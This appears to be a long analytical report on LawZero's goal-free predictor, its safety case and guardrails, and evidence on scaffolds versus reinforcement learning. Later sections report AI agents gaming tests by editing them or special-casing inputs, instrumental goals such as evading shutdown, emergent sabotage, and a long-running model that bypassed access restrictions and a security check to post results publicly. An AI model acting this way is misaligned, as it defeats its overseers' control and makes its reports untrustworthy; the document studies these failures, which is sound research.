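But the system as a whole has all three components of agency, so it is an agent again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that asking for action plans could bring back the risk of instrumental goals, which are subgoals, such as staying in operation, that help with almost any aim. If the owner would stop the program after reading a complaint, deleting the complaint may raise the probability of payment. The program will delete it if that action is among the candidates and scores highest, even though the predictor has no goal of its own.

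Picking the action with the highest score also favours overestimates. If eight actions would each succeed 60% of the time, and the predictor's errors are independent and typically about five percentage points, the highest score will average about 67%. Exact Bayesian probabilities would not have this bias on average, but a network that approximates them can. Errors that are harmless when a person asks one question can therefore mislead a program that searches many actions for the most promising one.

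### The 2026 safety case

In the summer of 2026 LawZero published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical argument about the predictor itself. The paper sets two main requirements for training, the first of which concerns the data. If a customer writes that payment is on its way, the system records that the customer wrote this and treats the truth of the claim as a separate question. The predictor then learns to explain what people write rather than to imitate it. The same treatment should weaken prompt injection, because an email telling the system to ignore its instructions becomes a record of what somebody wrote. Measurements, proofs and the results of running code enter the data as facts.

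The other requirement, consequence invariance, is that training must never favour a predictor because of what its answers cause. The developer may add records of what happened after a release to the data for a later training run, but can't use them to choose between versions of the current predictor. This would be awkward for a company selling predictors, because it could not try two versions on its customers and keep the one that collected more invoices, or even the one whose forecasts were more accurate.

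Bengio and colleagues illustrate consequence invariance with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, with the published forecast influencing the direction. A predictor that fully satisfied the condition could not push the number toward +5 from every starting point, because any pull toward +5 on one side would need an equal pull toward −5 on the other. It could still push the number toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the situation has, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many a realistic case would have.

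They then call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, after a safety check, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Their main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Among randomly initialised predictors with roughly the same training error, some share is dangerous, and R is the largest such share at any level of error. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 1,000.

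The case for a small R is that serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that damages the mental health of 100 users. For this to happen, the predictor would have to misjudge 100 critical moments per user as safe. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors often have a common cause. For example, a predictor that misunderstood one kind of distress might misjudge thousands of conversations.

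They argue that C should be small because consequence invariance removes any direct training signal that rewards harmful results. Neither C nor R can be computed in practice. Testers could refute a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous predictors, but no amount of testing could confirm it. The theorem's proof takes only a few lines once its conditions are granted, so the safety case depends on whether those conditions hold. The paper specifies what sorting text into facts and claims should achieve, but it does not give a finished method and leaves experiments to future work.

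The safety check, called a guardrail, uses the predictor to compare the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it doesn't. LawZero's example is a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system returns "noprediction".

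A check on each answer can miss harm that builds up over a loop. Suppose each of the printing firm's 400 answers raised the logarithm of the odds of some harm by 0.01, the threshold for withholding an answer was 0.05, and the increases added up. Every answer would pass, but together they would multiply the odds by about 55, turning a risk of one in 10,000 into about one in 180. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem and set a separate limit for the total, but how to divide it among individual answers still has to be worked out for each deployment. The guardrail would also need the record of earlier queries, because the predictor does not retain them.

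The paper has a rule for predictions that affect their own truth. If several answers would each prove correct, the scaffold chooses among them by explicit, auditable criteria, such as the lowest probability of harm. In the invoice loop, the customer's code would make that choice. The customer would be tempted to choose whichever answer makes payment most likely, which is not among the criteria the paper lists as acceptable.

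The safety case doesn't cover agents built on the predictor, deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), its announcement of the paper, LawZero acknowledges these limits but also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. For a customer who wants invoices paid, the trade-off between safety and finished work is more important, and the paper doesn't examine it. The paper supports the safety premise only for the predictor, so the premise still needs a separate argument for agents built on it.

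### Monitor, component or alternative

On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for LawZero. Canada is contributing 150 million and Germany €100 million (a little over 160 million Canadian dollars), according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero (2026) said in its press release that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing infrastructure in Canada.

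Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, called the project an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents". BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* instead described Scientist AI as a babysitter for other AIs. In its press release, LawZero mentions faster scientific research and guardrails for today's frontier models.

LawZero's most immediate aim is to build a monitor for other AI systems. Iulian Serban, who directs its research and development, said in LawZero's July announcement that Scientist AI would analyse those systems' actions and history and block harmful actions. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same arrangement, using the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch while the predictor estimates the consequences. The paper treats the predictor as one part of a wider system that also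 needs independent verification and operational controls. Such a monitor needs someone else's agent to watch, so it would supplement the agents now on sale rather than replace them.

The longer-term aim is to make the predictor a component of agents. The February 2025 proposal suggested that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails in place, might be a starting point for stronger safety guarantees. Bengio's April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, presented non-agentic AI as a possible first step toward safe agents. In July 2026 LawZero confirmed that it was working on "agentic extensions". An overview listed on LawZero's *Research* page describes a generator that supplies creative ideas and a neutral estimator that checks the generator's output. This is close to how the invoice loop separates proposing actions from scoring them.

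Wildberger's description fits how LawZero plans to train its predictor better than what it plans for the predictor to do. LawZero's design for a whole system, like the commercial proposal, puts any agency in a scaffold outside the weights. But LawZero wants the scaffold's code to be auditable and the predictor to check its outputs, while a company that only sold access to P(Y | X) would leave both to the customer.

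In the experiment on LawZero's research page, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues tested existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. While a model processed a particular sentence, they disturbed its internal activity by either switching off some of it or adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion weights could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. When the prompt included labelled examples, the models could also learn to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance.

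Developers have used the switching-off method, known as dropout, during training, so a model that can detect it might be able to tell training from use and behave differently in each. This is a reason to worry about ordinary models and to want a predictor with no goal that behaving differently would serve, but it isn't evidence that LawZero can build one.

### Objections

The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as an agent. If someone asked it how to cure cancer, the steps it gave might include building an agent to do it. The inference machine alone only estimates the probability of an answer that someone has already proposed, and the guardrail could withhold a dangerous answer. But a useful research system would include a generator that proposes plans, and people would carry some of them out.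 The objection is therefore sound for the system as a whole, and whether the guardrail can address it depends on how well it estimates harm several steps ahead.

Another objection in the post is that it is hard to see how an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 safety case largely avoids this problem because it allows the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers and forbids only training it on those effects.

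Training could also accidentally produce a hidden agent inside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an agent would have to make many coordinated errors, which are rare and which training penalises. The predictor's explanations also have to be consistent with its probabilities, so misleading reasoning should raise the training error. They concede that the network might encode beliefs it never expresses in words, and that nobody has solved the general problem of extracting all of a model's knowledge. If the theorem's conditions hold, it would still cover a hidden agent that works through many coordinated errors, but it does not cover a single wrong answer that does great damage.

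Leading models improve quickly and are expensive to match, so a predictor trained from scratch might not be ready until the agents it was meant to check have become too capable for it. The February 2025 plan allows for this with an interim guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues admit that such a guardrail would not be perfectly reliable, and that a model pretrained to imitate people may carry over human-like agency. LawZero could offer this guardrail much sooner, but the guardrail would not be a goal-free predictor.

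## How much of an agent's performance comes from the scaffold

LawZero has not finished its predictor, so nobody can yet test the usefulness premise on it. The evidence so far comes from ordinary language models. Researchers have compared the same model in different scaffolds, and have compared base models with copies trained by reinforcement learning.

### The same model in different scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, and the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a typical person. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reports how OpenAI's flagship model did in two scaffolds. The "Standard harness" is the same for every company's models, and the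 model itself has to write down whatever it will need later. The "Provider Adapter" uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts the history when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
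| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both scaffolds use the same setting, the gap between them is 36 to 80 points. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard scaffold by 34 points. The adapter was also cheaper, and it used about half as many tokens on the games both scaffolds solved.

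OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the public games in the official scaffold and 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and used compaction. The official scaffold discarded the private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's test of Astra also supports this conclusion.

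A customer can turn on both settings through OpenAI's API with very little programming. OpenAI also says it trains its models with their reasoning retained and long histories summarized, so a scaffold that removes both puts the model in conditions that were rare in its training. Part of the gap therefore comes from this mismatch, which a goal-free predictor would not have because it would not be trained this way.

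A large gap between scaffolds has another limitation as evidence. Write S(w, f) for the success rate of weights w in scaffold f. ARC Prize measured

S(trained, adapter) − S(trained, standard)

and the usefulness premise depends on S(predictor, f) for the best scaffold f that a customer could write. Both measured terms involve weights trained to act, so their difference doesn't determine the term that matters. A good scaffold may help only a model that can already use it. The SWE-agent researchers found this in 2024, when the interface that did so much for GPT-4 Turbo left several other models performing poorly.

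The model may write much of the scaffold itself. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a setup called PRO-LONG, which included a sandbox for running code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote four programs in turn, to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. The setup's builders had supplied an empty workspace, so the planning software came from the model's weights.

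### Thin scaffolds for software work

SWE-agent's special commands raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by seven points over an ordinary command line. In July 2025, members of the same team released mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that gives the model only the command line. They reported that it solved about 65% of SWE-bench Verified with Claude Sonnet 4, far more than any scaffold had achieved with GPT-4 Turbo.

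METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares simple scaffolds with commercial ones. METR is a research organization that evaluates AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR usually runs models in one of two scaffolds of its own. One is a basic ReAct loop. In the other, a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then executes the highest-rated one.

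METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. To see how much the results depended on the particular tasks, it recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what you would expect if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests Codex was worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

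The commercial scaffolds sometimes hindered the models. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. People using Claude Code and Codex often check in and correct the agent, but METR's tasks run without a person, so the test leaves out much of what those products are for. METR also used the general GPT-5, not the version OpenAI had trained for Codex. It doubted that the specialised version would more than double the time horizon, but even a smaller gain could matter a great deal to a customer.

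ReAct passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the results. It contains no instructions for diagnosing a bug, deciding what to test or recovering from a bad edit. If a model does as well in this loop as in a scaffold that the model's developer has refined for a year, those skills are almost certainly in the weights. But pretraining and reinforcement learning both change the weights, and METR's comparison cannot separate their effects.

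Triframe is relevant to the proposal to sell predictors because it divides the work much as the invoice loop does, with some calls proposing actions and others scoring them. METR's preliminary results suggest that GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in ReAct and that Opus 4.5 did worse. Proposing and scoring therefore doesn't reliably improve a model that has learned to choose actions itself. It might help a predictor more, because a predictor has no other way to choose actions.

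Developers now also train models to work with different scaffolds. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, lists generalization across scaffolds as one of three directions in which the team expanded its reinforcement learning. If this works, the choice of scaffold will matter less for models trained to act, and customers will gain less by writing their own.

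### Many attempts at one problem

To find out what reinforcement learning adds to a base model, researchers often compare the two over many attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt at a particular problem has a 5% chance of success, all 64 attempts fail with probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, so at least one succeeds 96% of the time. This doesn't hold if 5% is only the model's average across problems. For example, a model that solves half the problems 10% of the time and never solves the other half also averages 5%, but it will solve only about 50% of the problems, however many attempts it makes.

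Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the reward depended only on correct answers. On all the mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

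To check whether lucky guesses explained this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The base model had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24 of its 25 problems. The researchers also found that one model's single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while its pass@256 fell.

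To see how both can happen, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and training turns it into a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model leads by 60% to 5%. More attempts help only the base model, which on average overtakes the trained model at the 18th. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made models better at finding solutions the base model could already reach.

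For the usefulness premise, this means a predictor might have more skill than its first answer shows. But the customer still has to recognize the right attempt. Among 64 attempts with a 5% success rate, about 3 are right and 61 wrong. If the customer's check accepts every right attempt and one in ten of the wrong ones, about 9 attempts pass, and only a third of those are right. A programmer with good tests can do better. The printing firm has no such test for a letter it hasn't sent. A goal-free predictor could rate the drafts by estimating the chance of payment for each, but the selection would be only as good as those estimates.

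Many actions also cannot be retried. The firm can search its mailbox 64 times, but it cannot send the bookkeeper 64 emails and keep the one that worked. It could rehearse in a simulated office if somebody built one accurate enough. When a job allows only one real attempt, the customer is mostly paying for the higher first-attempt success rate that Yue and colleagues describe as mere efficiency.

### Better sampling from a base model

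In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) proposed a way to get more reliable first answers without training. They raise the probability of each complete text to a power, usually 4, and rescale the results to add up to one, which makes likely texts much more likely.

Raising the probabilities of complete texts to a power differs from lowering the temperature, a standard setting that sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model can begin a solution in two ways. The first beginning leads to a single continuation, with a total probability of 0.4. The second leads to three continuations with a probability of 0.2 each, or 0.6 together. Ordinary sampling picks the second beginning 60% of the time, and a lower temperature raises that share. Raising the probability of each complete text to the fourth power gives 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 for the first beginning and 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048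 for the second. The program then picks the first beginning 84% of the time, because it leads to the most probable complete text.

No program can list every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program extends the text by 192 tokens, then picks a random earlier point and has the model rewrite everything after it. It keeps the old or the new version according to a rule based on their probabilities under the model, and does this ten times before moving on. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, they obtained these scores:

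| Method | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Short programs (HumanEval) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling nearly matched reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the reinforcement learning had not covered. But low temperature alone closed two-thirds of the gap between the base model and the trained one in mathematics. Power sampling also generated about 8.8 times as many tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy, so the extra computation may not remain an obstacle.

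The gains shrink on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling on AIME, a school mathematics competition that developers also used to test o1 and R1. On the 2025 problems, a base model with 4 billion weights scored 9.58% with standard sampling and 13.75% with power sampling, but it also scored 13.33% when it took the most likely token each time. On the 2024 problems, power sampling did slightly worse than standard sampling. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

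Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the gain from reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, the base model solved 10.00% in one attempt and a copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 19.32%. The researchers ran both models on the same text as it was generated. Wherever the models' most likely next tokens differed, the program used the trained model's token, and everywhere else it sampled from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but this method scored 18.44%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain.

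A scaffold can supply a little of this. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its score to 13.23%. The trained model also wrote "Wait" far more often, usually before checking something. When Zhang and colleagues wrote a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, the score fell to 4.48%. Using the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed gave 14.74%. Most of the benefit came from choosing the right token at a few points, and the program got those choices from the trained model.

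This result partly fits Boaz Barak's forklift analogy, since the base model wrote 96% of the text. But a customer has to be able to write the thin layer he describes, and none of the fixed rules came close.

Power sampling has a further problem in an agent because it works by rewriting earlier text, and a scaffold cannot take back an email it has sent. Power sampling can therefore improve the reasoning and the tool call within one pass, before the scaffold acts, but not the whole trajectory.

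### Reinforcement learning on search tasks

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends pass@k to agents by also varying T, the number of times the model may use a tool in one attempt. Some questions need at least two searches in a fixed order, so more attempts with one search each don't help. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model has to search for the film first to learn whom to search for next.

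Zhai and colleagues trained two versions of an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion weights on the same 200 problems, one by imitation of expert trajectories and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. They then gave the original and both versions 64 attempts at each of 100 new two-step questions, with up to five searches per attempt. The original model solved 77 questions at least once, the version trained by reinforcement learning 81, and the version trained by imitation 73.

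They conclude that reinforcement learning teaches agents to solve problems that were previously out of reach, contrary to what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. The evidence is thin, because the trained model solved only five questions that the original didn't, and failed one that the original solved. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. Failing 64 times also doesn't show that a problem is out of reach, since a model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would fail every time in 27% of cases. On the first attempt, the trained model did slightly worse than the original, 33.5% against 36.3%, which suggests that the training had not worked very well.

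Cui and colleagues read the wider literature differently. They write that reinforcement learning has left the limits of base models "largely unbreached", which they attribute partly to the enormous number of possible actions and the scarcity of rewards.

This dispute matters less to a customer than reliability does, because small error rates compound over a long job. The closest evidence on realistic work is still Qin and colleagues' comparison on SWE-bench Verified. The post-trained models solved far more problems than their base versions, although in a different scaffold.

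### Customers who add the training themselves

A customer who cannot supply these choices from a scaffold could try to train them into the weights. Cursor, the code-editor company, has done this on a large scale. It built Composer 2, released in March 2026, from Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot AI model with published weights. According to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor first continued pretraining on mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning in an environment that closely copied its own editor. The company found that better prediction after the continued pretraining led to better results after reinforcement learning.

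The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's size as 1.04 trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion at a time, and attributes its success mainly to more training and a close match between training and the intended work. Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that roughly a quarter of the computation behind the finished model went into the Kimi base, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. That would mean Cursor used about three times as much computation as Moonshot. Cursor's share is far larger than in Barak's estimate for GPT-3.5, where everything after pretraining took about a thousandth of the total, although Robinson's figure includes Cursor's extra pretraining as well as its reinforcement learning.

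Cursor followed the same recipe for Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the model ranked third on a coding-agent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and second on both time and cost per task. Cursor had started by building a scaffold around other companies' models, and had now trained a competitive model to run inside it. Having its own model also left Cursor less exposed when OpenAI moved to end its access.

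Composer is good evidence that a customer with enough money can make a strong agent from a model it did not pretrain. It is weaker evidence for the usefulness premise. Moonshot had trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on tool-use trajectories and with reinforcement learning, so Cursor probably did not start from anything close to a goal-free predictor. And Cursor got its results by rewarding the model for completing tasks. A customer who did the same to a predictor would have an agent with trained preferences in its weights, and would lose whatever safety the predictor had offered. The responsibility premise would be less affected, because the customer would have chosen the rewards.

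Smaller customers could rent the equipment. Moonshot said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a Fireworks AI service that hosts both reinforcement learning and inference. Such a service can supply processors and training software, but the customer has to bring the tasks and a way to check the results. The printing firm might have only a dozen late invoices in a month, and would wait weeks for each result. Zhai and colleagues' experiment was closer to what a small firm could manage. It used only 200 problems and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, but it didn't improve the success rate on the first attempt.

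A customer might also buy good answers and train a smaller model to reproduce them, a method called distillation. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-weight mathematics model with a version that DeepSeek had trained on solutions from R1. The distilled version did better at every number of attempts they tested, unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning, which lost their lead as attempts increased. It had evidently learned methods from R1's solutions that the original model rarely or never found.

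Copying can also narrow a model. The imitator in Zhai and colleagues' experiment failed seven questions that the original model could solve, and solved three that the original could not. Over 64 attempts at a question, it averaged about 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the original. DeepSeek had used about 800,000 examples and Zhai and colleagues only 200, which may explain much of the difference.

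Kuaishou made KAT-Coder-V2 by distillation. It trained five expert models, for fields such as software engineering and web search, and then trained a single model to match the experts on the single model's own attempts. Kuaishou reported that this model solved 79.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Kuaishou owned all five experts and could give the single model detailed feedback on each token. A customer who buys answers usually receives only the text, often without the reasoning that produced it, and the seller's terms may forbid using that text to train a competing model.

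Distillation also needs a teacher that can already do the job. If the printing firm buys probabilities from a goal-free predictor and trains a student on them, it gets a smaller predictor. To get a student that acts, the firm needs trajectories from an agent that somebody has probably trained with rewards. Distillation can spread agency from one company's weights to another's, but if nobody trained models to act, there would be no such trajectories to buy.

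### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons tested a strong goal-free predictor in a strong scaffold on long tasks, and no such experiment appears to have been published. The base models in these studies were mostly small and predicted text rather than the consequences of actions. The scaffold comparisons used models trained to act.

A fair test would start with one pretrained model whose training data contained no agent trajectories. Researchers would train one copy to give accurate probabilities for the results of actions, using records of what happened after each action but no rewards for success. They would train another copy by agentic reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. Two equally skilled teams would then each build the best scaffold they could for one of the models. The predictor's scaffold could propose, score and check actions, while the agent's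 scaffold would stay simple. The tasks would take a skilled person several hours and include some irreversible steps. The researchers would need to record the number of tasks completed, the cost, the time taken and any harmful actions.

*K2-Horizon*'s early checkpoints would allow a cheap but imperfect pilot. Qin and colleagues' own early checkpoint performed poorly, which suggests that a goal-free predictor would start far behind. But they used that checkpoint to write the next action directly, and nobody had trained it to forecast results or built a scaffold around its forecasts.

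## How models trained to act behave beyond their instructions

The safety premise has had no direct test either, because nobody has compared the behavior of agents built around goal-free predictors with that of agents built around models trained to act. But researchers have measured how reinforcement learning changes a model's behavior, and in 2026 OpenAI published detailed accounts of agents that went far beyond their assignments.

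### What an outcome reward leaves out

Suppose a developer trains a model to write a function that calculates the interest on a late invoice. The prompt includes an instruction not to change the tests. The reward is 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise. Whoever wrote the third test made an arithmetic mistake, so a correct function fails it. The developer runs four attempts and converts the rewards into advantages in the usual way:

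| What the model does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a correct function and submits it | 0 | −1 |
| Reports that the third test looks wrong, and stops | 0 | −1 |
| Writes code that recognises the three test invoices and returns the expected amounts | 1 | +1 |
| Fails eleven times, then changes the third test | 1 | +1 |

The update makes the last two attempts more probable. Because one advantage applies to the whole attempt, the last one trains the model both to keep going after eleven failures and to edit the test. The reward does not depend on the instruction about the tests, so the instruction has no effect on the update. A customer would probably have preferred the report about the faulty test, but the update makes that report less probable.

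Researchers call this reward hacking, which means the model earns the reward in a way the developer did not intend. Both kinds in the table have occurred in practice. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes the model writing code that handled only a test's specific cases and changing tests to match its code's output. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes the system card. It argues that nobody at Anthropic wanted this behavior, but that the available training methods reward any cheating that gets past the check.

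A developer can look for cheating and give it no reward. Suppose the check catches a fraction q of the cheats, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability p. If a cheat always works unless it is caught, cheating earns more on average when

1 − q > p

If a model can do a task honestly 90% of the time, a check that catches only 20% of cheats is enough to make honesty the better strategy. On an impossible task, honest work never succeeds, so cheating is the better strategy unless the check catches every case.

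The developer can also give a partial reward, s, for reporting that a task can't be done. OpenAI did something similar with codex-1. If the check catches 80% of cheats, any s above 0.2 makes an honest report earn more on average than cheating on an impossible task. However, it also makes giving up earn more than an honest attempt on any task where the attempt would succeed less than a fraction s of the time. Those hard tasks are often the ones customers want a persistent agent for.

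### Experiments on reward hacking and instrumental goals

A model that has learned to cheat on coding tests might also pick up broader habits, including instrumental goals such as staying in operation. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tested models for such goals in 76 scenarios, covering behaviors such as evading shutdown, running copies of itself and strategically appearing aligned. A second model judged the responses. Models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, showed instrumental goals in about 43% of cases, compared with about 21% for models tuned on human preferences. But the models also differed in size, data and developer, so the training method may not explain the gap.

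Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, removed most of those differences by running the same 76 scenarios on one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. The model showed an instrumental goal in 25.0% of scenarios after fine-tuning on demonstrations and 38.2% after preference tuning. The rate peaked at 46.1% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 11.8% by the end. Between the end of fine-tuning on demonstrations and the end of reinforcement learning, 13 scenarios stopped showing an instrumental goal and 3 started. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. A larger version of the model began at 35.5% and ended at 22.4%.

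This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the simple view that more reinforcement learning means more instrumental goals. Two judge models agreed on only 69% of yes-or-no verdicts on average and 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens, which could have lowered the later scores if the model had learned to reason longer before answering. Both studies examined what models wrote about imagined situations, after training that mostly rewarded answers rather than work with tools.

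*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., Anthropic, November 2025) reports an experiment closer to the conditions in which developers train agents. The researchers trained a pretrained model on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's real training, chosen because a model could cheat in them. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests of deception and sabotage unrelated to its rewards. When the researchers used it through Claude Code to work on the code for their own study, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but much of its misconduct in agent tasks remained.

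When the training prompt told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the broader misconduct fell by 75 to 90%, though the model still cheated almost every time. The spread from cheating to other misconduct therefore seems to depend on whether the model learns cheating as something permitted or as a violation. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the 12% is not an estimate for the models Anthropic sells.

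Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI models trained to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test, though they did worse on most of the paper's other evaluations. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained models to have a particular character, then rewarded them for cheating. The models took harmful actions slightly more often in an agent test, but severe misconduct stayed near zero. Reinforcement learning on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, which nobody had deliberately made easy to cheat on, also increased lying on a test of honesty. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits improved behaviour on tests the training had not covered.

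*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) offers the comparison that best isolates training with tools. The researchers trained instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion weights to answer harmless factual questions with a search engine, rewarding correct answers in the right format. They then gave the original and trained models harmful requests. With ordinary prompts, the trained Qwen models refused about as strongly as the originals, with scores of 92.5% and 91.8%. But in a diagnostic condition where the model began searching before it could refuse, the safety of its searches fell by up to 69.6% relative to the original.

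The reward explains much of this. A search that closely follows the question usually finds the answer, so training favours it. The original models had learned to turn a harmful request into a harmless search, such as one about the legal consequences of a crime, but the new training did not reward that habit. As accuracy on ordinary questions rose over 200 training steps, safety under the diagnostic condition fell. A customer who tested the trained model with ordinary prompts would have noticed little of this decline, at least with Qwen.

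The researchers also made the trained models as safe as the originals, without losing accuracy, by adding a training penalty for internal activity associated with harmful searches. So training with tools doesn't have to make a model less safe, but in this case the developer had to discover the problem and be able to change the training. A customer with only API access couldn't easily do either.

### OpenAI's long-running model

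OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes problems with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction on what they could access, but this one often kept trying.

In one case, OpenAI asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only to an internal chat. The task used a public benchmark whose own instructions call for submitting results to a public website. The model spent about an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access, then posted its results publicly. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check and stated this purpose both in its reasoning and to the user.

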